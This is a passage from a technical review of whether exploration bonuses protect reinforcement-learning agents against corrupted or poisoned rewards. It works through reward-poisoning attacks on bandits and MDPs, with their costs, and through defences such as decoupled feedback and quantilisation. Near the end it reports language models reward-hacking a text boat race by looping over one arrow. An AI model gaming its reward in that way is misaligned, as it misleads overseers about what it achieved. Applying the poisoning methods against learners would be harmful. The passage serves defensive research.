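The right weight depends on how far apart the true rewards are, which is what the agent is trying to find out, so a designer can't know it in advance. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, met the same problem with uncorrupted rewards. They tuned the exploration parameters of several methods on a task with two options that paid out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The lost reward kept growing in proportion to the number of steps when a parameter was too small, and grew only logarithmically but was large from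 the start when it was too large. For a version of $\epsilon$-greedy whose random exploration fades over time, no single setting worked reasonably well on all seven of their tasks.

### Bonuses that shrink and bonuses that grow

In the example, right's bonus changes only when the agent visits right. If it is too small to bring the agent back today, it will be too small in a million steps. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules avoid this. The version that Auer and colleagues analysed, for rewards between 0 and 1, scores each option as

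$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ counts all the agent's choices so far. A visit to an option raises its $n$ and shrinks its bonus. A visit to any other option raises only $t$, so the neglected option's bonus grows. The logarithm rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, which guarantees that the agent will eventually try every option again, as George Washington University's *3.3 Upper Confidence Boundary (UCB)*, a page of course notes, explains.

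If the bonus is $10\sqrt{\ln t / n}$ instead of $10/\sqrt{n}$, the agent that failed goes back to right at step 18, receives an uncorrupted reward of 10 and keeps choosing right.

RND is one of the bonuses that shrink. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) lists it among methods that encourage visits to a state only until the agent has enough samples. This is sensible if the environment never changes, but otherwise the agent has no reason to go back and check for changes. The start and end of an attack are both changes of this kind. When the attack ends, for example, an option that used to give a reward of −10 now gives 10.

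An attack that begins late can therefore do more damage than the table suggests. Suppose the agent has visited right 1,000 times and received the true reward of 10 each time. With $\beta = 12$, the bonus there has dropped to about 0.4. If the agent keeps a plain average, the attacker needs more than 800 false rewards to bring it below left's. But Q-learning with a fixed learning rate gives more weight to recent rewards. At a rate of 0.1, six rewards of −10 lower the estimate from 10 to 0.6, and after a seventh the agent never chooses right again. The bonus doesn't prevent this because it is so small after that many visits.

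In tasks with many states, the agent also has to find its way back to promising regions. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls the failure to do so detachment. In its account, each visit lowers the bonus until the agent has no incentive to return. If the agent then forgets the route, it must relearn it without the bonuses that guided it the first time. A false reward could make this worse, because the region behind it may still be unfamiliar even though the path there no longer earns the agent anything.

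Some bonuses don't run out. In Dyna-Q+, an early agent that *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity* describes, the bonus for each state grew with the time since the agent last visited it. Suppose that in the three-option example the bonus grows by 0.01 per step. The agent would then return to right after about 1,100 steps, and a persistent attacker would have to alter another reward every 1,100 steps for as long as training lasted. If the rewards were uncorrupted, the repeated checks on the two worse options would reduce the agent's total reward by only about 0.2 per cent. But an agent with a million neglected states can't visit each one every thousand steps. Dyna-Q+ also needs a model of its environment, which is hard to build for large tasks.

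*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses RND in a bonus that does not fade over training. The agent records the states it visits in a memory that it empties at the start of every episode, such as a new game. The first visit to a state within an episode therefore earns a high bonus, even if the agent has been there thousands of times before. The RND error multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5. As a state becomes familiar over training, the factor falls to 1, which leaves the per-episode bonus in place.

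A permanent bonus would distort the final behaviour, so the agent learns a family of policies with different bonus weights, including zero. It was the first agent to score above zero on *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-crafted features, averaging 8,400 points. Badia and colleagues used only uncorrupted rewards. Their design should suit premise 2 better than plain RND does, because the exploring policies keep returning to familiar places and the zero-weight policy can learn from what they find.

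### How attackers beat a growing bonus

A growing bonus makes the agent return to an option it has been avoiding, but a persistent attacker can corrupt the reward each time it does. In the three-option example with the bonus $10\sqrt{\ln t/n}$, an attacker who changes the reward to −10 whenever the agent chooses right needs to alter only about a dozen rewards in a million steps. The attacker then needs to alter one more reward each time the length of training grows by a factor of about 3.4.

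Jun and colleagues prove a general result of this type for an attacker that sees which option the learner chose and the reward it received, but doesn't know the true average rewards. Whenever the learner picks something other than the attacker's favourite, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that option's average safely below the favourite's. Against UCB, and against $\epsilon$-greedy with fading exploration, this makes the learner pick the attacker's favourite almost all the time, with total changes to the rewards that grow only with $\log T$.

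*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) presents an attack on UCB that needs less total corruption. If the attacker knows the length of training, $T$, it can calculate the bonus's maximum size and corrupt a single reward by enough to outweigh it. In the example, one reward of −37 for going right keeps the agent away for a million steps. For a billion steps, the attacker would need −45. When the length of training is unknown, the attacker lowers the option's average by a larger margin each time the learner returns. In both cases, the total corruption grows with about $\sqrt{\log T}$, and Zuo proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less.

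Random exploration is harder to attack. Zuo proves that the cost of attacking $\epsilon$-greedy with decaying exploration must grow at least as fast as $\log T$. The learner makes some visits at random regardless of its estimates, and the attacker has to corrupt the rewards from these visits too. A UCB learner always chooses the option with the highest score, which the attacker can calculate. Zuo suggests that UCB, perhaps the most popular bandit algorithm, may also be the easiest to exploit.

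All these attacks need a reward channel that lets through large or numerous false rewards. An attack that stops early or has a small fixed budget can't keep up with a bonus that keeps growing, so premise 2 is well supported in these cases. If the agent returns to every option indefinitely and averages the rewards it receives, the effect of a fixed number of false rewards on those averages shrinks toward zero, whatever their size.

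### Poisoning in tasks with many states

The robustness result for Q-learning described earlier covers the opposite case, in which the attacker can alter every reward forever, but each by no more than the cap $B$. In Zhang and colleagues' five-state corridor example, the result guarantees safety only if $B$ is below 0.0069, about 7 per cent of the penalty for a single move. They suggest raising this limit by designing rewards that make the best action better than the others by a wide margin.

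They give a second certificate for an attacker with a particular target policy, based on the state where that policy loses the most value compared with the best one. If $B$ is below the resulting limit, the attacker can't hold the agent to the target policy, but the agent may still not settle on the right one. In the corridor, the two certificates' limits happen to be equal.

Both certificates require that the agent keep trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrink suitably. Their $\epsilon$-greedy agent can meet the first condition because its $\epsilon$ is constant. The three-option agent with $\beta = 10$ doesn't meet it, because it visits right only once. These certificates therefore don't cover an agent that explores only through a shrinking bonus, however weak the attacker is.

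For stronger attackers, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two strategies. A non-adaptive attack fixes in advance how much to change the reward for each state and action, so that the policy the attacker wants becomes the best one under the altered rewards. In the corridor, this is certain to work if $B$ is above 0.132. Their fast adaptive attack uses the agent's Q-table to lead the agent to one target state at a time, beginning with those farthest from the start, and teaches it the desired action there before moving on.

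The fast attack, with a cap of 1, took about 30 steps to impose its policy on the corridor agent, averaged over 1,000 runs, while the non-adaptive attack, with a cap of 0.2, took about 9,430. The gap persisted when every attacker had a cap of 2 and the corridors ranged from 3 to 12 states. The time grew roughly exponentially with corridor length for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive ones. With a cap of 0.1, the adaptive attacks lost their advantage, but both kinds still succeeded, so a cap of 0.132 is enough for success but not necessary.

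The proof that the fast attack needs only polynomial time has conditions of its own. The changes must be large enough that the cap never interferes, and the attacker may care about only a few states, at most a number that grows with the logarithm of the total. The exponential figure for the non-adaptive attack is an upper bound, and it comes from the way $\epsilon$-greedy explores. An agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ that prefers to move right will move left only one step in twenty. If it starts beside the goal and returns there whenever it finishes, the recurrence in the paper gives these average times to get further left:

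| Places to the left of the start | Average steps to get there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 420 |
| 3 | 8,040 |
| 4 | 152,840 |

Each extra place multiplies the time by about 19. The non-adaptive attack is slow because the agent hardly ever reaches the far states, where the attacker would give it false rewards.

A curiosity bonus would probably take the agent there much sooner. If the attack had ended by then, the agent would find the honest rewards and premise 2 would hold. If the attack were still running, the agent might learn the attacker's policy sooner instead. Zhang and colleagues didn't test curious agents, but their bound on how long a non-adaptive attack needs rises with the fifth power of the time the agent takes to try everything.

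*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that efficient learning can "backfire" in this way for a broad class of algorithms. The class includes any learner whose share of mistaken steps shrinks towards zero, such as several methods based on UCB. The attacker leaves the rewards for its preferred actions alone and lowers the others until the policy it wants is the best available. An efficient learner soon learns that policy and rarely tries anything else, so the attacker rarely has to change a reward. As training gets longer, the average change to the reward per step shrinks towards zero.

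The attacker doesn't even have to know the environment beforehand. Rakhsha and colleagues consider a series of learners that face the same task one after another, such as personal assistants that each adapt to a user. The attacker first replaces every reward the early learners receive with the result of a coin flip, 0 or 1. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this makes those learners try every action in every state often enough for the attacker to estimate the true rewards and how the environment works. The attacker then calculates the changes it needs and poisons the later learners, with not much more effort than if it had known everything from the start.

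## Why novelty cannot reveal the true reward

When exploration rescued the three-option agent, the attacker had already left, so the agent received uncorrupted rewards when it returned. Premise 3 is the more general claim that more visits bring better information about the true reward, which is false if the reward channel stays corrupted.

### Two worlds that look the same

This example removes the third option and compares two worlds. In both, the reward channel always reports −10 for right. The true reward for right is 10 in world A, where the report is wrong, and −10 in world B, where the channel works properly. Left has a true reward of 1 in both worlds, and the channel reports it correctly.

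In both worlds, the agent sees the same observations and receives 1 for left and −10 for right. An RND agent also calculates the same bonuses, since these depend only on its observations and its networks' weights. If it starts with the same weights and draws the same random numbers, it will behave identically in A and B, however long it trains and whatever its bonus weight.

Suppose the agent begins with some probability of being in each world. Bayes' rule gives the odds after any history of actions, observations and rewards:

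$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{history})}{P(B \mid \text{history})} = \frac{P(\text{history} \mid A)}{P(\text{history} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Every history is equally likely in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds between the two worlds are the same after a million visits to right as they were at the start.

An RND agent whose bonus has faded goes left, which is the best choice in B but loses 9 per step in A compared with going right. Always going right is the best choice in A but loses 11 per step in B. A cautious designer could instead make the agent go right with probability $p$, so that its average loss per step is $9(1-p)$ in A and $11p$ in B. The worst-case loss is smallest at $p = 0.45$, where it is 4.95 per step in either world. If the designer thinks A is more than 55 per cent likely, always going right has the lower expected loss, but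 exploration cannot provide that probability.

Real tasks can contain clues about the true reward. Suppose going right leads to a room full of gold in A and a room full of ash in B. An agent with information about the value of gold could tell the worlds apart, but RND doesn't supply that information. Its target network is random, so gold and ash would both tend to earn a high bonus at first and a low one later. The agent needs another source of information to connect what it sees with what the designer wants.

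### What extra visits can correct

Repeated visits don't correct a consistent error, such as the dirt sensor reading a dark carpet as clean. If the agent averages the rewards it receives from right in world A, the average stays 20 too low.

Visits do help when the channel is wrong only some of the time. Suppose the true reward for right is 10, but the agent observes −10 on a fraction $q$ of visits. The average observed reward settles at $10 - 20q$, which is above left's 1 as long as fewer than 45 per cent of the rewards are false. A curiosity bonus that supplies the visits would then lead the agent to the correct choice. If each false reward were −100, the limit would fall to about 8 per cent. So premise 3 can hold when false rewards are rare and small enough. The agent can't confirm that they are by visiting more often, because a channel that falsifies 60 per cent of the rewards looks the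 same as an option whose true reward is −10 on 60 per cent of visits and 10 otherwise.

Sometimes the agent receives no reward reading. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies agents that assume an option is good until its reward shows otherwise. This works if the agent always sees the reward, because each low reward reduces the estimate and leads the agent to try other options. It can fail when the agent sees the rewards for only some of its actions. A novelty bonus could fail here for a different reason. It would shrink with each visit even if the agent had learned nothing about the reward, so the agent might stop visiting a place before finding out what it was worth.

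### The general impossibility result

Everitt and colleagues formalise the problem as a Corrupt Reward MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. Their version adds a corruption function $C_s$ for each state $s$, which turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ into the reward the agent observes:

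$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In the boat race, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged on most of the course but turns a true reward of 0 into a high observed reward in the lagoon. $C_s$ does not change during training, so the model represents systematic errors better than it represents an attacker who adapts.

The "no free lunch" theorem for corrupted rewards assumes that rewards lie on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1 and that the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or corruption function. Under these assumptions, every policy's worst-case regret (the true reward it loses compared with the best policy) is at least half that of the worst policy.

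The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Wherever the true reward is $r$ in the first, it is $1-r$ in the second, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and after $t$ steps its expected true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$. In the pair with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the agent must fall short of the best policy by at least half that gap in one of the two worlds.

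The theorem covers any rule, including a randomised one, that chooses actions from the states, actions and observed rewards so far. This includes RND, which uses only that history and its random starting weights. In the two-world example, the hedging agent does slightly better than the theorem's limit, losing 4.95 when the worst choice loses 11. This is possible because the example treats left's reward as known to be correct, which the theorem does not allow.

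Limiting corruption to a few states doesn't solve the problem either. Everitt and colleagues also consider easier problems, in which few states are corrupt, many have high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. In some of these problems, even an ideal agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise expected true reward has close to the worst possible regret. After exploring every state, it settles on the one with the most promising observed reward, which may be corrupt. If 100 states are open to corruption, its long-run regret can be 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. A curiosity bonus would not help, because the agent has already visited every state.

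### Checking a reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the state corrupts the reading, the agent gets no other evidence to correct it. For example, the robot in the shower learns the reward for showering from a sensor that the shower has short-circuited. It could leave the shower and ask somebody in the kitchen, which would give it information that doesn't depend on the broken sensor.

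Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, because the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. If information received in at most $q$ states is corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q = 2$, for example, it needs observations from five states. At most two can be wrong, so at least three agree on the correct answer. An ordinary agent can observe each state's reward from only one state, which is enough only if that state is known to be safe.

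They judge that occasional careful evaluations by a human could realistically meet the condition, as could stories that describe the value of many different situations. Inferring the reward from a human's actions is less reliable, because the agent sees those actions only from its current state, and a fault there can make it misread them.

Curiosity could help the agent reach the viewpoints. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it gets there, and the bound on how long this takes includes the factor $|\mathcal{A}|^{2D}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states furthest apart, by the best route. With four actions and $D = 10$, that factor is about a trillion. An agent with a novelty bonus would probably reach the viewpoints much sooner, although Everitt and colleagues didn't test this. The protection against corrupted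 rewards would still come from the independent readings.

### Choosing at random among good states

Where no such readings are available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation. The agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If most of the states on the list are honest, it will probably avoid the corrupt ones. Under their assumptions, which include many truly good states, the best threshold limits the long-run regret per step to

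$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

where $q$ of the $n$ states are corrupt. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

An experiment tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each truly worth 0.9, and the remaining tiles gave a reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The softmax rule chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates.

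| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The first agent never stopped exploring, yet it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, because the reward of 1 there was higher than the 0.9 available elsewhere. The quantilising agents usually did far better, but their results varied widely between runs because each run depended on one random choice. With a single goal tile and the higher threshold, quantilising helped very little.

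The kind of randomness matters. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to an uncorrupted state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that picks random actions mostly ends up in the corrupt state, because more actions lead there. A quantilising agent picks between the two states with equal probability. RND does nothing comparable, because the agent goes back to maximising the observed reward once the bonus has faded.

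Quantilisation also protects only against states that look too good. In world A, corruption makes the only good state look bad, so that state is never on the list. The assumption that there are many good states is partly meant to exclude this situation.

Other assumptions can also help. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that the true reward changes smoothly between neighbouring states, while corruption causes sharp spikes. In two small grid worlds, a standard agent trained on the corrupted reward scored 73 on that reward but 48 on the true one. An agent that looked for spikes achieved a true score of 64, the best possible, and needed about twice as much data as an agent that could see the true reward. Its extra knowledge comes from the smoothness assumption, so a corruption that changed as gradually as the true reward would presumably go undetected.

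### Tasks that resist poisoning

Some tasks are hard to poison even when the learner has no special defence. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) give an example with two states in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Each episode lasts two steps, and at each step the agent either stays in its current state or switches to the other. Staying earns a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching always earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to always stay.

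The attacker may alter only the rewards for switching, and the altered rewards must lie between 0 and 1. If the attack works, the agent will stay nearly all the time, so the attacker will alter few rewards.

Staying twice in the first room earns 0.5. The attacker can cut the reward for switching to 0, but the agent can then stay in the second room and earn a true reward of 0.6. Switching first is still better by 0.1, so the attack fails. It would succeed if the attacker could report a reward below −0.1 for switching. Rangi and colleagues prove that when false rewards can be any size, an attacker can make any efficient learner follow any policy, with a total change to the rewards that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

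Shared features can also protect options from attack. In a linear bandit, each option has a known list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three options, whose features are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the average rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the agent to prefer the first option.

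If the agent mostly picks the first option and receives its true reward, it learns that the second weight is 1. Call its estimate of the first weight $w$. It then expects $2+w$ from the second option and $2-w$ from the third. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which is higher than the first option's reward of 1. The attacker can't avoid this without repeatedly altering the first option's reward. If the third option is removed, the attack becomes possible, because false rewards can lead the agent to estimate $w$ as $-2$ and so expect 0 from the second option.

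Left and right in the two-world example share no features. Wang and colleagues show that an attacker can always succeed with little corruption when options are independent in this way. They also simulated attacks on 30 options that did share features, in cases where their test predicted that an attack would work. The attacks steered both LinUCB, which explores through a bonus for uncertain options, and a learner designed to tolerate corruption, although the second learner took more corruption to steer.

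### A test for attackable tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this analysis to tasks with many states. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a list of features, and the rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in those features. The attacker wants to impose a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ while keeping the total change to the rewards sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

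Their test looks for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger$ that make the target policy look best by as wide a margin as possible:

$$\epsilon^* = \max_{\theta^\dagger}\; \min_{h,\,s,\,a \neq \pi^\dagger(s)} \left[ Q^\dagger_h(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) - Q^\dagger_h(s,a) \right]$$

$Q^\dagger_h$ is the long-run value under the false rewards at step $h$ of an episode, and the minimum covers only states that the target policy visits. The false weights must leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged and can't exceed a fixed size. This is a standard convex optimisation problem when there are finitely many states and actions.

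The task is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^*$ is positive. When it is, the attacker uses the false weights to set the reward whenever the agent departs from the target policy, and otherwise does nothing. The result holds against every no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss per episode shrinks to zero. As with the efficient learners that Rakhsha and colleagues studied, the attacker soon has few rewards left to alter. In the two-room example, $\epsilon^*$ is the 0.5 from staying minus the 0.6 from switching, or −0.1.

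When $\epsilon^*$ is zero or negative, at least one ordinary learner resists every attack of sublinear cost. The learner in the proof is LSVI-UCB, which estimates long-run values from the features and adds a bonus where its estimate is uncertain. This robustness applies to one target policy, so an attacker who can't impose that policy might still be able to impose another harmful one. It also assumes that the attack's cost is sublinear, but a broken sensor can misreport every reward forever.

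To test the prediction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues needed tasks with linear structure, which realistic tasks rarely have. They used a neural network to learn approximate linear descriptions of four standard tasks. Because the network's training is partly random, the same task could be attackable in one description and robust in another. For each task, they collected 100 attackable and 100 robust descriptions and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. In Half-Cheetah, for instance, the attacker's goal was to make a simulated two-legged robot run backwards.

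| Task | Attack succeeded where predicted | Attack failed where predicted |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

These figures are based on whether the agent learned the attacker's behaviour. The total reward corruption also matched the prediction in at least 92 per cent of cases for every task. It levelled off in the attackable versions and generally kept growing in the robust ones. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the guarantee applies to the learned description and may not hold for the original task.

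### Where the robustness comes from

These results don't support premise 3, although the learners had exploration bonuses. LSVI-UCB used the same kind of bonus in the attackable and robust versions of each task, but its policy moved towards the attacker's target only in the attackable versions. The versions differed in their features, so the bonus can't explain the difference in results. But none of these experiments removed the bonus, and it may well be necessary, because a learner that stopped exploring too early could get stuck with a bad policy even in a robust task.

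RND in particular could fail on a task that the test classes as robust. The theorem guarantees only that some no-regret learner resists the corrupted reward, and nobody has proved that RND with a neural network is one. LSVI-UCB's bonus measures the uncertainty in its value estimates, which combine evidence from every option that shares a feature, whereas RND's bonus measures only how unfamiliar an observation is.

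A designer would also find the test hard to use, because it requires the true rewards for the target policy's actions, and a designer who had reliable true rewards could train on them directly. An attacker can use the test more easily. In the version of the attack where the attacker starts without knowing the environment, it sees each original reward before replacing it, so it can estimate the true rewards the test requires.

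The designer would also need accurate features. On small artificial tasks, even slight errors in the features could often reverse the test's result. Moderate errors in the reward weights rarely changed the result when $\epsilon^*$ was far from zero, but at the highest error level the test was right in only 60 per cent of borderline cases.

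## Experiments on exploration under corrupted rewards

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no direct test of RND, ICM or count-based bonuses as a defence against noisy, sign-flipped or deliberately poisoned rewards. Such a test may still exist, for example in work on noisy human preferences, which the searches did not cover.

The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have varied the amount of random exploration under corrupted rewards and tested novelty-seeking under uncorrupted but misleading rewards. Some recent work on language models with faulty graders comes closer to a direct test.

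### Random exploration in a grid world

In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández studied how an agent's exploration rate affects its resistance to false rewards. Their agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles, and they averaged results over 50 random layouts. The goals lay 20 to 25 steps from the start and gave a reward of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. All other squares gave 0.

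The agent learned with SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next instead of the best available one. It explored using ε-greedy or softmax, at rates from 0 to 1, with ten runs per setting. The attacker started at episode 1,000, when the agent had learned a route, and flipped the sign of each goal reward with probability $p$.

At $p = 0.3$, every ε-greedy agent got much worse within a few episodes. Those with low exploration rates then partly recovered, but the attack destroyed the policy of the agent that never explored. The softmax agents did not recover. When $p$ was above 0.4, all the learned policies failed.

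Exploration that decreased over time worked better. Majadas and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes, with the attack running from the start. When $p$ was below 0.3, the agent ended up performing almost as well as it did with uncorrupted rewards. When $p$ was 0.3 or 0.4, its policy got worse once ε had fallen far enough, and at 0.5 or more the agent failed in every episode.

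Agents failed before half the rewards were false, even though at $p = 0.4$ a goal worth 1 still gives an average reward of 0.2, which is better than the 0 available elsewhere. SARSA gives extra weight to recent rewards, so a run of false ones can push the estimate for the goal below zero. With the study's learning rate of 0.125, a false reward of −1 changes the estimate $Q$ for the final move to $0.875Q - 0.125$. An estimate of 0.2 falls below zero after two false rewards in a row, and an estimate of 1 after six. Wandering around the empty grid then looks better than reaching the goal, and an agent that never explores has no reason to go back. This lock-in fits the study's finding that consecutive false rewards do the most damage.

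The scoring also favoured low exploration. Majadas and colleagues measured the discounted reward that agents collected during training, while they were still making random moves. With a discount factor of 0.95, a goal worth 1 contributes about 0.36 if the agent reaches it in 20 steps and 0.13 if it takes 40. Random moves delay reaching the goal, so an agent that makes many of them scores badly even if its estimates are correct. The agent with fading exploration avoided this penalty by the end of training.

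Random exploration also differs from novelty-seeking. An ε-greedy agent makes the same share of random moves in familiar and unfamiliar places, so it rarely reaches a neglected region 20 steps away. A novelty bonus can draw an agent along the whole route. But by episode 1,000 the bonus would have faded at the familiar goal and would do little to bring a locked-in agent back there. It might lead the agent to a different goal, but the attacker would flip the rewards there too. We therefore can't infer from the grid-world results whether RND would help or harm.

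### Poisoning deep learners in eight tasks

Xu and colleagues, whose results on Hopper appeared earlier, attacked neural-network learners on eight standard tasks. Four have a few discrete actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a spacecraft, and four involve simulated robots with continuous controls. The learners used six algorithms, none with a curiosity bonus. In the main experiments, the attacker altered between 0.5 and 20 per cent of the rewards.

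One attack made the learner avoid certain actions, and another made it settle on arbitrary ones. In most combinations of task and algorithm, at least one of these attacks made the learner's policy much worse. The exceptions included one form of deep Q-learning on the spacecraft task. As on Hopper, altering rewards at random moments usually did little harm.

The table shows average scores on Hopper over ten runs when the attack made the learner avoid certain actions. It includes an extra test with only 0.1 per cent of rewards altered.

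| Share of rewards altered | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,502 | 3,496 |
| 0.1% | 3,443 | 3,463 |
| 0.5% | 2,845 | 3,335 |
| 1% | 159 | 2,220 |
| 2% | 23 | 55 |

SAC includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions random. SAC kept more than half its score at 1 per cent corruption, where TD3 collapsed, but it collapsed at 2 per cent. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the entropy bonus may not be why SAC did better.

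Xu and colleagues checked part of their explanation, that learners stop sampling the actions that matter, in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. After the first few rounds of training, the agents rarely took the actions that the attacker would punish. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that more sampling would have saved the agents, because the attacker would have kept punishing those actions until its budget ran out.

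Exploration might help if it uses up the attacker's budget before training ends. In a run of 600,000 steps, an attacker limited to 1 per cent can alter 6,000 rewards. An agent that took the punished actions on 5 per cent of its steps would exhaust this budget after 120,000 steps, and all its later rewards would be uncorrupted. If it took them on only 0.5 per cent of steps, the attacker could punish every one until training ended. A curiosity bonus might make the agent take these actions often enough to defeat the attack, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

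Xu and colleagues propose changing the exploration rule to allow for corrupted rewards. In a simple version, the agent assumes that up to $k$ of an option's $n$ rewards are false, each by at most $B$. The average could then be wrong by as much as $kB/n$, so the agent adds this amount to its usual bonus. In the three-option example, setting $k = 1$ and $B = 20$ would soon bring the agent back to the option that one false reward had made look bad. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that applied the idea to small tasks, but they did not test it with neural networks.

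### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Majadas and colleagues found that agents that explored less were more resilient, while Xu and colleagues blame vulnerability on too little sampling. These findings are mostly compatible if we consider which actions the agents sampled. In the grid world, agents with low exploration rates followed the known route more often, so they reached the goal more often and received more true rewards than false ones. Random moves interfered with this. In the attacks on deep learners, the agent had stopped taking the important actions. Both results fit the idea that a learner needs to keep sampling the actions that matter, which random exploration can make more or less likely.

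The attackers' limits also differed. Xu and colleagues' attacker could alter only a fixed number of rewards. The grid-world attacker flipped a fixed proportion of goal rewards, so the agent could not exhaust the attacker's supply of flips by reaching goals more often.

The two studies also used tasks that give rewards at very different rates. In the grid world, if the agent reaches a goal in 25 steps, flipping 30 per cent of goal rewards changes the reward on only about 1.2 per cent of steps. Xu and colleagues flipped a similar share, 1 per cent, in robot tasks that give a reward at every step. SAC's score on Hopper did not fall, and two learners on HalfCheetah, a running robot, lost about 20 per cent. Each false reward does more damage in the grid world because the agent gets all its information about the task from one reward per episode. Designers usually add curiosity bonuses to tasks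 like this one, where rewards are rare.

### Novelty and misleading but honest rewards

Novelty-seeking has helped agents escape traps in which a correct reward leads them towards a poor solution. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a walking task with such a trap for a simulated humanoid. Agents trained only on the reward got stuck in every run. Agents trained only to seek new behaviour avoided the trap but made slow progress. With the best method, the agent walked into the trap, and the method then increased the weight on novelty until the agent got out. On the ordinary walking task, this method scored about as well as the reward-only method.

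*Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar result. An ordinary agent learned to collect reward by leaning forward at an angle that made it fall over easily. An agent with an incentive to vary its behaviour started the same way but later learned to walk.

These experiments support premise 2, that a bonus can bring an agent back to options it has neglected. They don't test premise 3, because the rewards were correct and better behaviour earned more reward. If an attacker kept the reward inside a trap higher than any reward outside, an agent that escaped would have a reason to go back. The method that adjusts its weight on novelty raises that weight when the agent gets stuck, so a false reward that kept rising might never trigger the increase.

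### Curiosity bonuses and faulty graders

Developers often train language models with a grader, either a program that checks each answer or another model that scores it. A faulty grader corrupts the reward. Several groups have recently added curiosity bonuses to this kind of training, but in some of their designs the grader controls the bonus.

*CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability, but caps it at the size of the grader's reward divided by a constant. If the constant is 2, an answer with a reward of 1 can earn a bonus of at most 0.5, and one with a reward of 0 earns none. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describe bonuses that the model earns only when the grader accepts the answer. This stops the model from earning reward for strange but wrong answers. But if the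 grader wrongly rejects a good answer, the model loses both the reward and the bonus, and if the grader accepts a bad one, the bonus can increase the incentive to give it. Premise 1 fails here because the bonus depends on the reward channel.

RND is harder to use with language models because it needs extra networks, which *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) identifies as a significant complication at large scale. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies RND to a language model by computing the bonus from the model's internal activations. Its experiments used maths problems with checkable answers, so they don't show how well RND works with a faulty grader.

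*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested other kinds of exploration on flawed rewards. Çağatan and Zhao converted small grid-world tasks into text and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each task has an observed reward, which the model learns from, and a hidden true reward. In a boat race, the larger models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. This earned them an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps.

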